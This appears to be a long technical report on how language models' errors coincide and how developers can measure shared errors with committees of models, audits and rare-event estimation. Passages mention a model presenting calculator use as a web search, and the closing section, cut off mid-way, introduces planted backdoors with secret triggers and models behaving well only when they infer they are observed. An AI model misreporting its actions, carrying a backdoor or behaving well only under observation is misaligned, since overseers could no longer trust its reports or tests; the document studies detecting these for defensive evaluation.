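The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, pair this formula with the classical limits on *J* for fixed error rates:

max(0, *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1) ≤ *J* ≤ min(*p*₁, *p*₂)

The rate at which two models are both wrong can't exceed the error rate of the more accurate one. Their errors are certain to overlap only if their error rates add up to more than 100%.

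On yes-or-no questions, comparison exposes one model's error exactly when the other model is right. The coverage of the first model's errors is therefore

*C* = 1 − *J*/*p*₁

Suppose the first model is wrong on 2% of such questions and the second on 3%:

| Error correlation | Joint error | Disagreement between the models | Coverage of the first model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.06% | 4.88% | 97% |
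| 0.3 | 0.78% | 3.45% | 61% |
| 0.81 (upper limit) | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Even a correlation of 0.3 makes joint errors 13 times as common as they would be if the models erred independently. The correlation can't exceed 0.81 here, because the second model makes some errors that the first does not. The models disagree less as they share more errors.

If both models have the same error rate *p* and their errors have correlation ρ, the hidden share of each model's errors is *p* + ρ(1 − *p*), which is close to ρ when errors are rare. For a fixed ρ, more accurate models leave fewer errors hidden in total, but the share of errors that disagreement reveals never rises above 1 − ρ.

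Gorbett and colleagues point out that a less similar second model doesn't always help, because it may also be less accurate. If we replaced the 3% model with one that has a correlation of only 0.2 with the first but errs on 10% of questions, joint error would rise to 1.04% and coverage would fall to 48%.

When a task has more than two possible answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but on 22 of those they did not all choose the same wrong label, so comparing their answers would still have exposed a problem. For such tasks, *J* in the coverage formula should count only the cases in which both models give the same wrong answer.

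### Why separately built systems fail together

Software engineers once hoped that independent development would make errors independent. In N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification, and the system compares the outputs or takes a majority vote. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have revived interest in this method by making extra versions cheap to produce.

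Knight and Leveson tested this hope in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They report that the Airbus A310 already had two programs controlling its slats and flaps, and that a Swedish railway already turned its signals red if two programs disagreed. Some engineers had also proposed running pairs of programs on huge numbers of test cases without checking their outputs against the right answers, assuming that programs that agreed were correct.

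Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs for Knight and Leveson's experiment. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately and received 15 examples with the expected outputs, and their programs had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every program on a million more random cases. They counted a failure if any of a program's 241 results differed from those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

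The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so that independence would predict. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Being at different universities didn't prevent overlap, although its extent varied greatly between pairs:

| Virginia program and Irvine program | Failures of each | Both failed | Expected if independent | Coverage of the more reliable program's failures |
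|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 323 | 0.3 | 0% or more |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 325 | 2 | at least 65% |
| 3 and 22 | 2,297 and 9,656 | 52 | 22 | at least 98% |

The first pair reached the upper limit because program 20 failed on every case that program 8 failed on. The coverage figures are minimums because two programs could fail on the same case with different outputs.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in pure mathematics but not at the limited precision the programs used. Others tested whether three points lay on a line by checking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson blame neither mistake on the specification. They suggest that ordinary testing may remove the mistakes peculiar to one programmer and leave the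 ones that many people make. Requiring every model in a committee to pass the same held-out test may have a similar effect.

The experiment used students and one small problem, and Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to other programs. It also did not show that using several versions is useless. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report that groups of three programs voting by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

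### Some inputs are harder than others

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why independent work does not produce independent failures. They treat writing a program as a random draw from all the programs that programmers might write. The difficulty θ(*x*) of an input *x* is the probability that a program drawn in this way fails on it. Two separate draws both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over inputs gives

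*J* = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average failure rate, so its square is the joint failure rate if two models fail independently. The variance of difficulty is the amount by which the actual joint failure rate exceeds this. Since a variance is never negative, joint failures are on average at least as common as they would be under independence, and equally common only if every input is equally difficult.

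For example, suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each program fails on a hard input half the time, independently of the others, and never fails on the rest. Each program's average failure rate is 0.5%, so if failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would both fail on 0.0025% of them. They actually both fail on 1% × ½ × ½ = 0.25%, a hundred times as many. Someone who doesn't know which inputs are hard can infer from the first program's failure that the input must be hard, so the second program's chance of failing on it is 50% rather than 0.5%.

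The same argument applies to neural networks if each draw is a training run with a new random seed. The hard inputs are those on which a shortcut that many runs learn fails, such as the passive sentences that nearly every copy of BERT got wrong.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods. An input may be hard under method A and easy under method B, so each method has its own difficulty function:

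*J* = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, in which case the programs fail together less often than independent ones would. Suppose each method has its own 1% of hard inputs and fails on half of them. The joint failure rate is 0.25% if the two hard sets are identical, 0.0025% (the independent rate) if they overlap only by chance, and zero if they don't overlap.

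Littlewood and colleagues see no current way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project, but even a smaller positive covariance is an improvement. Littlewood and Miller proved that, for systems that fail only when every member fails, spreading members evenly over the available methods is best, other things being equal. A developer with three sources of training data and enough compute for five models should therefore train two models on each of two sources and one on the third, rather than three on one source and one on each of the others.

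### How much a larger committee adds

Suppose *k* models have the same error rate, and every pair has error correlation ρ. If each error indicator has variance σ², the average of all *k* has variance σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)/*k*. The average of *n* independent indicators has variance σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent votes:

*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

As the committee grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. With a correlation of 0.3, five models are worth 2.3 votes, ten are worth 2.7 and a hundred are worth 3.3.

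Kohli calculated that the nine models in that experiment were worth 2.18 independent votes. When all nine gave the same label, it was right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of this gap may reflect ambiguous questions, because the "right" label was the majority choice of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included many items that divided them.

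The effective number of votes measures how much averaging or voting helps, but it does not determine how often the whole committee shares an error. For example, two committees could each have members with an error rate of 0.5% and a pairwise error correlation of about 0.5. In committee A, each model fails on its own random half of the same 1% of inputs. In committee B, every model fails on the same 0.25% of inputs, and its other errors are scattered at random.

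| Number of models | All wrong in committee A | All wrong in committee B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.25% |

Adding models to committee A exposes nearly all its errors, but in committee B half of each model's errors stay hidden no matter how many models are added. A developer who had measured only pairs of models could not tell the two committees apart, and both have the same effective number of votes, about 1.8 for ten models.

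Comparing outputs is also safer than voting on them. Eckhardt and Lee show that on inputs where more than half of all possible programs fail, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If five models each have an independent 60% chance of getting a yes-or-no question wrong, their majority is wrong 68% of the time. But all five are wrong together only 8% of the time, so they would usually disagree, which would alert a person to the problem.

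### A random audit of the agreed inputs

Logical consistency checks can reveal some shared errors without labels, but finding the rest requires people to label inputs on which the models agree. The developer runs the committee on a large sample of realistic inputs and randomly selects some of those on which every member gives the same answer. People then decide the right answer for each, preferably before seeing the models' answer, since unanimity could sway them.

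Suppose the developer finds no errors among *n* inputs on which the models agree. If the models were wrong on a fraction *q* of all such inputs, the chance of this result would be (1 − *q*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*qn*). This falls to 5% when *qn* is about 3, so the developer can be 95% confident that *q* is below 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

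| Error rate to rule out | Labels for 95% confidence | Labels for 99% confidence | Work for 95%, at a minute per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.6 million | 50,000 hours |

The work in the last row would take one person about 25 years full-time. Littlewood and colleagues use the same reasoning for safety software, and mention that engineers completed a test of this kind on the system that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. A program can check whether a reactor would have shut down, but a person has to judge many of a language model's answers.

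The limit rises if the audit finds errors. One error among *n* inputs gives a 95% limit of about 4.7/*n*, and two give 6.3/*n*, so a single error among 3,000 inputs raises the limit from 0.10% to 0.16%. If the developer then retrains the models, they can't use the old sample to show that the repair worked on other inputs, because the new models may have learned only the answers to the sampled ones. Littlewood and colleagues recommend conservatively treating repaired software as a new program and counting only the tests it has passed since the repair.

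The limit also covers only errors that the judges notice. If they recognize 80% of the models' errors, an audit of *n* labels that finds no errors gives a limit of 3/(0.8*n*), or 0.125% for 3,000 labels. If the judges completely share the models' misconception, the audit can't detect it.

Multiplying two models' error rates gives their joint error rate only if their errors are independent, so it isn't a safe way to avoid collecting the millions of labels. If audits show that each model errs on at most one input in 1,000, independence would put the joint rate at one in a million or less. But when both rates are exactly one in 1,000, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors makes the joint rate about one in 3,300. Even a correlation of 0.01 makes it about one in 91,000, 11 times the independent rate. Measuring such a small correlation would take about as many labels as measuring the joint errors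 directly. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must be extremely reliable.

### Combining the audit with the disputed inputs

A model's overall error rate is a weighted average of its error rates on disputed and agreed inputs. If *D* is the share of inputs on which the committee disagrees, and *e*_D and *e*_A are the model's error rates on disputed and agreed inputs, then

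error rate = *D* *e*_D + (1 − *D*) *e*_A

Consider again the two models with error rates of 2% and 3% and a correlation of 0.3. They disagree on 3.45% of inputs, which the developer can measure without labels. Suppose people judge 400 disputed inputs and 1,000 agreed ones, chosen at random within each group:

| | Share of all inputs | Judged | First model's errors | Contribution to its error rate |
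|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 3.45% | 400 | 142 (35.5%) | 1.22% |
| Agreed | 96.55% | 1,000 | 8 (0.8%) | 0.77% |
| Total | 100% | 1,400 | 150 | 2.0% |

Dividing 150 errors by 1,400 judgements would give 10.7%, which is too high because disputed inputs make up a much larger share of the sample than of the pool. The weights correct for this. The combined estimate has a standard error of 0.28 percentage points, compared with 0.37 for 1,400 inputs drawn at random from the whole pool.

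The developer can also use the table to estimate coverage without knowing the correlation. Disputed inputs account for 1.22 percentage points of the first model's 2.0% error rate, so disagreement exposes about 61% of that model's errors.

Over 90% of the variance in the estimated error rate comes from the agreed inputs, because there are so many of them. A developer who wants a more precise estimate should therefore use most additional labels on agreed inputs. But labeling a disputed input is about 44 times as likely to reveal one of the first model's errors as labeling an agreed one, so a developer who mainly wants to find errors to fix should label more disputed inputs.

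If people judge every disputed input and find no errors among *n* agreed ones, the first term of the formula is known and the second is at most (1 − *D*) × 3/*n* with 95% confidence. With *n* = 3,000, shared errors add less than 0.1 percentage points at that confidence level. This limit holds only for the distribution of inputs the developer sampled from.

### Estimating very rare behaviour

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent at the scale of public use. Several recent methods use an automatic test for a specific behaviour, which lets them detect it at lower rates than a human audit can. They are useful once a developer knows what to look for, but they can't detect an unintended rule that nobody has described.

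The most direct method is to collect more examples and have a model judge them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and let a newer model reply. GPT-5 Thinking then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the predicted rates typically differed from the rates measured later by a factor of 1.5.

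The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later measured 35.2, which is 21 times as many. The prediction was too low mostly because their simulation did not fully reproduce the real environment. Even with a better simulation, sample size would limit the method, and OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Replacing human judges with a model also brings back the problem of joint error, this time between the judge and the model under test.

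Another method makes the behaviour more common, then corrects the estimate to account for this. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activations so that it gave more harmful replies to a fixed request. They weighted each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A reply that the altered model was 2,000 times as likely to produce therefore counted as 1/2,000 of a failure. The average of these weights over all replies, with harmless ones counting as zero, estimates the original model's failure rate. This technique, called importance sampling, could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies.

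Angell and colleagues also showed how much an audit can miss by checking only one reply per input. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the likeliest next token. When it generated 10,000 random replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests. But these rates apply to particular wordings, and harmless-looking changes to a request could alter them by several orders of magnitude.

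To search over inputs as well, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, divide a rare event into a series of more common ones. For excessively long replies, the procedure works roughly as follows:

1. Generate random prompts and measure the length of each reply.
2. Keep a fixed share of the prompts, such as the tenth with the longest replies, and use the shortest of these replies as a threshold.
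3. Make small random changes to the kept prompts, and accept only changes that leave the reply above the threshold.
4. Repeat with higher thresholds until the replies reach the target length, then multiply the shares.

Four stages that each keep a tenth of the prompts correspond to a probability of one in 10,000. The method can work with as few as 200 replies and needs no access to the model's internals. However, the prompts come from a mathematical construction based on another model's vocabulary, so Eshra and colleagues say the results don't estimate how often real users would see the behaviour. The method also needs a score that rises as prompts get closer to triggering the failure. Reply length works well, but there may be no score that rises gradually when a model suddenly gives a wrong answer on one kind of refund request.

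Rare-event estimates can be badly wrong, and checking them requires knowing the true rate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested methods for estimating how often a small network would make a particular token its top choice, with true rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs producing the token often found none and estimated zero. Another method recombined parts of the network's internal activations as if they were independent, and tended to overestimate the rates of the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which works in stages like that of Eshra and colleagues, was often more accurate. But the method that overestimated did better when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, which a developer worried about a catastrophic failure might prefer.

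Extrapolation is one way to go beyond the inputs tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability that each test query would produce a given behaviour, such as help with dangerous chemistry. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably with the number of queries, which allowed forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as were tested. These forecasts depend on later queries coming from the same distribution as the test queries. If a new group of users asks about something absent from the test queries, the trend can't be used to predict how the model will respond.

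## How far the errors of language models coincide

Language models from different companies often give the same wrong answer. The largest measurements come from public leaderboards, which record how each model answered each test question. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice answers from 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 on one from the AI company Hugging Face, with over 12,000 questions on each. For every pair of models, it measures how often the two chose the same option on questions that both got wrong.

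| Leaderboard | Same wrong option, average pair | If models chose wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Measuring agreement only on questions that both models got wrong corrects for their accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are independent, so any two accurate models look alike when agreement is measured over all questions.

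Kim and colleagues then estimated what makes two models' errors match more often. On Helm, having the same maker added only 2 percentage points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often. On Hugging Face, having the same maker added 7 points and having the same architecture added another 8, while the same difference in accuracy added only 5. Makers' names can also be a poor guide to how often errors match. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

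Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compare two models' agreement with what independent models of the same accuracy would show. Their measure, CAPA, is

κ = (*A*_obs − *A*_exp)/(1 − *A*_exp)

*A*_obs is the chance that the models choose the same option if each draws its answer from its own probabilities. If they give the right option average probabilities *q*₁ and *q*₂, and every question has *k* options, then

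*A*_exp = *q*₁*q*₂ + (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)/(*k* − 1)

CAPA is 0 when models are independent and 1 when they agree completely. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. CAPA rose with accuracy on both of the difficult benchmarks they used.

The two measures can give very different impressions of the same models. Suppose two pairs of models each answer 1,000 questions with four options, and every model gets 100 wrong:

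| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions both get wrong | 40 | 12 |
| Questions both get wrong with the same option | 30 | 9 |
| Same option when both are wrong | 75% | 75% |
| CAPA, using only the chosen options | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Share of each model's errors that comparison hides | 30% | 9% |

Kim and colleagues' rate is the same for both pairs because it doesn't measure how often both models get the same question wrong. The 60% on Helm therefore doesn't mean that 60% of a model's errors would stay hidden.

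Shared errors also affect models that judge other models. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 others without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Kim and colleagues found that a judge overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marks the errors they share as correct. A developer who uses a model to settle disagreements within a committee can therefore miss errors that those disagreements had exposed.

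### Whether hard questions explain the overlap

Both measures treat all questions as equally difficult, but variation in difficulty is enough to make separate systems fail together, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for programs. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty did not explain their trend.

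Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested the explanation with a model from educational testing. It gives the probability that model *j* answers item *i* correctly as

Φ(*aᵢθⱼ* + *dᵢ*)

where Φ is the normal distribution function, *θⱼ* is the model's ability, *dᵢ* is how easy the item is, and *aᵢ* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Only correlation beyond these probabilities counted as excess. On Helm, most of the excess disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

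But the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they used only OpenAI's models, they found no excess correlation, because any question that all of them missed looked hard. The excess reappeared as they added models from other companies. On the more varied Hugging Face data, some excess remained, and the models formed two clusters that corresponded more closely to who had built them than to which subjects they were good at.

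Kohli measured difficulty separately, by how much 100 people disagreed about each item. This measure explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, or 13.5% when the items were divided more finely. So the items that are hard for models are often not the ones that divide people, and an estimate of difficulty based on models' answers may partly measure their shared errors.

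Comparing two models misses the errors they share, whatever the cause, but the cause affects the remedy. Replacing the second model can help if the errors come from a common origin, but probably not if the question is hard for every current model.

### False claims that two models both accept

Gorbett and colleagues measured the hidden errors directly by giving 15 open models true and false claims from five datasets. The models came from five families and ranged from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Two models falsely agree when both accept the same false claim, and the false agreement rate is the share of false claims on which this happens.

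Measuring that rate requires labels, but the researchers found a lower bound that doesn't. They pair each claim with a complement so that exactly one of the two is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error, whichever claim is false. The share of pairs on which this happens is the consistency floor.

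In their example, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim. The floor is therefore 6%, and the actual rate of false agreement is 10%. In the other four, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, and without labels this looks the same as a correct answer. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no unlabelled method can raise the floor without further assumptions, because swapping which claim is true would turn correct agreement into shared error without changing the models' answers.

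In the experiments, the floor accounted for 71% to 98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. Much of this came from the models' tendency to say yes to everything. After the researchers corrected for that tendency, the floor accounted for 30% to 78%. Models that rarely contradict themselves can therefore still share many errors, so a low floor is not reassuring. The method also requires valid complements. For example, "The policy covers this lamp" and "The policy does not cover this lamp" would be valid complements only if the policy settles whether the lamp is covered.

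The researchers also tested linear probes, which are simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples to tell from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. The simplest kind uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims. With these probes, false agreement was 9.1%, against 13.3% for the models' ordinary answers at the same rate of saying yes. By the joint-error formula, most of this reduction came from the probes making fewer errors. The overlap expected from independent errors fell from 9.3% to 5.4% of false claims, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The comparison favours the probes because they used labelled data and the ordinary answers did not.

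Choosing the second model from another family did lower the error correlation, but this made little difference to false agreement:

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, simplest probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, simplest probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

This is partly because two families contained only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average and appeared only in the right-hand column. Without them, the correlation was still lower across families, but false agreement was one percentage point lower with the simplest probes and no lower with the others. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a difference in family is a poor guide to how many errors two models share. On average, disagreement exposed only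 about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors.

Gorbett and colleagues also trained a classifier to rank the claims that both probes accepted by how likely they were to be shared errors. A developer could use this ranking to choose which agreed inputs to audit. On one dataset of simple factual statements, reviewing the top 10% would have found 78% of the shared errors. The chance of ranking a random shared error above a random correct agreement averaged 0.82 on familiar datasets, but on new ones, where a developer would most need the ranking, it was only 0.64 to 0.66.

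### When a whole panel fails

Larger panels have similar problems. Kohli's panel of nine judges was equivalent to about two independent votes and never clearly beat its best single judge. On one dataset the panel was right 77.7% of the time and the best judge 84.2%. The three pairs with the most strongly correlated errors all came from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best judges tended to fail on the same items. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each of the seven companies left 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the 2.09 expected from seven judges with the full panel's average correlation. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

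Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, counted how often every model in a pool gets the same question wrong. On a set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 17, or 5.2%. The rate estimated from correlations between pairs of models was only 2.1% to 2.3%. As with committees A and B in the previous section, judging a committee by its pairs can hide how often all its members fail together, though the size of the gap here is uncertain because there were only 17 such failures.

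Question format also mattered. On 79 graduate-level science questions with answer options, at least one model was always right. When Chen removed the options, every model failed on ten of them (12.7%). If 50 models guessed at random among four options, the chance that all would be wrong is less than one in a million, so multiple-choice tests can hide gaps in knowledge that all the models share. Chen counts a joint failure even when the wrong answers differ. Such failures limit what voting can achieve, but a developer who compares outputs could still notice many of them.

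*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. This figure seems to be the share that chose the most popular wrong option. If so, two randomly chosen models that both got a question wrong would have given the same answer less often, about 76% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%.

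Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. At least one model erred on 210 questions, but all 15 erred on only five. Comparing every output would therefore have exposed an error on at least 205 questions, whereas a majority vote would have returned about 48 wrong answers. But people would have had to examine two thirds of the test. Flaws in the test also explain some of the five questions that every model missed. One required a document that the models never received, and Manrique and colleagues classify another as ambiguous.

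They also found that models grouped by ability rather than maker, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But their measure included agreement on correct answers, which automatically makes accurate models look similar. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), which tests 12 models on commonsense traps, has the opposite problem. Claude Opus 4.7 appeared in all five of the least similar pairs. That ranking uses the rate at which both models in a pair fail, which is bound to be low when one of them seldom fails. The low rate is a good reason to include Opus 4.7 in a committee, but weak evidence against the trend that Goel and colleagues found.

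Models' errors also coincide outside multiple-choice questions. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated unfamiliar quantities. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or about 0.65 after limiting the influence of extreme items. Errors were not clearly more similar between models from the same family than between models from different families.

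### Choosing models that fail differently

The best evidence that developers can choose useful diversity comes from Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They collected repeated answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together. If *C*(*x*) is the compressed length of answer *x*, and *xy* is the two answers joined end to end, the distance between them is

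(*C*(*xy*) − min{*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)}) / max{*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)}

Two answers that each compress to 400 bytes, and together to 600, have a distance of 0.5. If they had nothing in common, they would compress to 800 bytes together and the distance would be 1. The researchers also measured the distance after shuffling the bytes within each answer, which let them remove the part that comes from length and choice of characters. The remainder reflects how a model orders and structures its answers. They call it inferred generative-process diversity, though it is calculated only from outputs and doesn't reveal a model's internal workings.

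On ten benchmarks, more diverse pairs of models gave the same wrong answer less often. With accuracy and similarity of meaning held fixed, the rank correlation was modest, averaging −0.22, but negative on every benchmark. Tieman and Markou then compared the 200 most diverse of the 501,942 possible groups of five models with equally accurate groups. Under majority vote, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for the other groups, and 72.4 correct answers, compared with 71.6.

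The exception was a stricter rule, under which a group answers only if at least four of its five models agree. The diverse groups then abstained more often, but the answers they gave were no more accurate. This rule is closer to how a developer would use a committee before release, where diversity would send more questions to people without making near-unanimous agreement more trustworthy.

Chen also found that diversity helps when the models are similarly accurate. Three answers from different models beat three from the best single model by 2.7 percentage points on average. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from that single model and 0.42 between answers from different models. When Chen combined models of unequal accuracy, voting usually did worse than the best model alone.

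These findings conflict less than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Gorbett and colleagues call the benefit of mixing families largely illusory, while Tieman and Markou present selection by diversity as a practical tool. But false agreement fell by about a tenth in Gorbett and colleagues' more favourable comparison, and wrong majority answers fell by about a tenth in Tieman and Markou's study. Neither study found a way to make errors close to independent. The studies differ mainly in how they chose the models and what they counted. A model's family is a crude sign of how it behaves, while the compression measure uses the model's actual answers. A group of five can also outvote an error that two members share, which a pair cannot do.

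### Evidence on harmful behaviour

Nearly all these measurements use questions with known answers. Whether two models share a false belief about law or arithmetic may be weak evidence of whether both would deceive a user or help with an attack. The failures that matter most before release may also be much rarer than the errors on these tests.

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models from three families. A language model labelled the responses, and two people checked a sample. At least one model responded harmfully to 509 of the prompts. Of these, 159 drew a harmful response from exactly one model, and 18 from all seven. Comparing the seven models would therefore have revealed disagreement on 96% of the 509 prompts.

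The failures were still far from independent. If the models had failed independently at the same rates, they would have produced harmful responses to about 1,370 different prompts instead of 509. Models from the same family again shared failures, with 43 prompts drawing harmful responses from all three Gemma models and no other model. The models were small by current standards, and many of the prompts were openly malicious, so the 96% may not hold for stronger models or for harmful behaviour in response to ordinary requests.

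*Manifold of Failure* (2026) divided a range of behaviours into 625 cells and recorded where each of five models was vulnerable. In each pair of models, both were vulnerable in 48% to 69% of the cells where at least one was. The overlap was greatest between Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which come from different companies. The three Anthropic models overlapped less with one another, at 48% to 55%.

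Hiring decisions are closer to real use than exam questions. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a different model to choose a quarter of the applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants received no interviews, whereas independent choices would have excluded 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates for every job, so shared error may not account for the whole difference.

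### Choosing a second model

A developer choosing a model to compare with an existing one should consider accuracy on the task before origin. Suppose the existing model is wrong on 5% of yes-or-no questions, and the error correlations are those that Gorbett and colleagues measured with their simplest probes:

| Second model | Its error rate | Error correlation | Share of the first model's errors exposed | Questions in dispute |
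|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 5% | 0.36 | 61% | 6.1% |
| Different family | 5% | 0.26 | 70% | 7.0% |
| Different family | 10% | 0.26 | 56% | 10.6% |
| Same family | 2.5% | 0.36 | 73% | 4.8% |

Choosing the second model from a different family helps when the two candidates are equally accurate. A less accurate model from another family exposes fewer of the first model's errors than a model from the same family that is as accurate as the first, and it gives people many more disagreements to judge. The more accurate model from the same family, in the last row, exposes the most errors and leaves the fewest disagreements to judge. However, accurate models tend to make more similar errors, and this model would lose its lead over the equally accurate model from another family if the correlation between its errors and the first model's rose above about 0.40.

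Published correlations are only a starting point, because they vary so much between pairs of models and between tasks. The developer should shortlist accurate candidates of different origins, run them on the same labelled inputs, and count how often each repeats the existing model's wrong answers. The inputs should cover the kinds of behaviour that matter for the release, in free text if that is how people will use the model. A thousand inputs would contain about 50 of the existing model's errors, enough to estimate the share of them that a candidate would expose, give or take roughly 13 percentage points. That would rule out a poor partner but often couldn't tell two good ones apart, in which case the developer can keep both and compare all three models.

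## Failures that are planted or concealed

A second model with a different origin can expose accidental failures, but two other kinds of failure are harder to find. Someone may have planted a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only on inputs that contain a secret trigger. Or a model may behave well only when it infers that it is being observed. In both cases, another model could answer differently, but the search may never reach an input that reveals the difference.

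| Kind of failure | Model that would disagree | Why a search may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental misgeneralization | One that learned another rule | The failing inputs are rare or missing from the pool |
| Planted behaviour | One that nobody tampered with | Only the attacker knows the trigger |
| Good behaviour only under observation | One trained without the cause | The search itself looks like a test |

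### Relearning a suspect model from its own outputs

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) treats planted changes as a game between an attacker and a defender, in which every function outputs yes or no and belongs to a known class.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f*.
2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
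3. The attacker chooses a changed function *f*\*, which must differ from *f* on the trigger but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to tell which it is.

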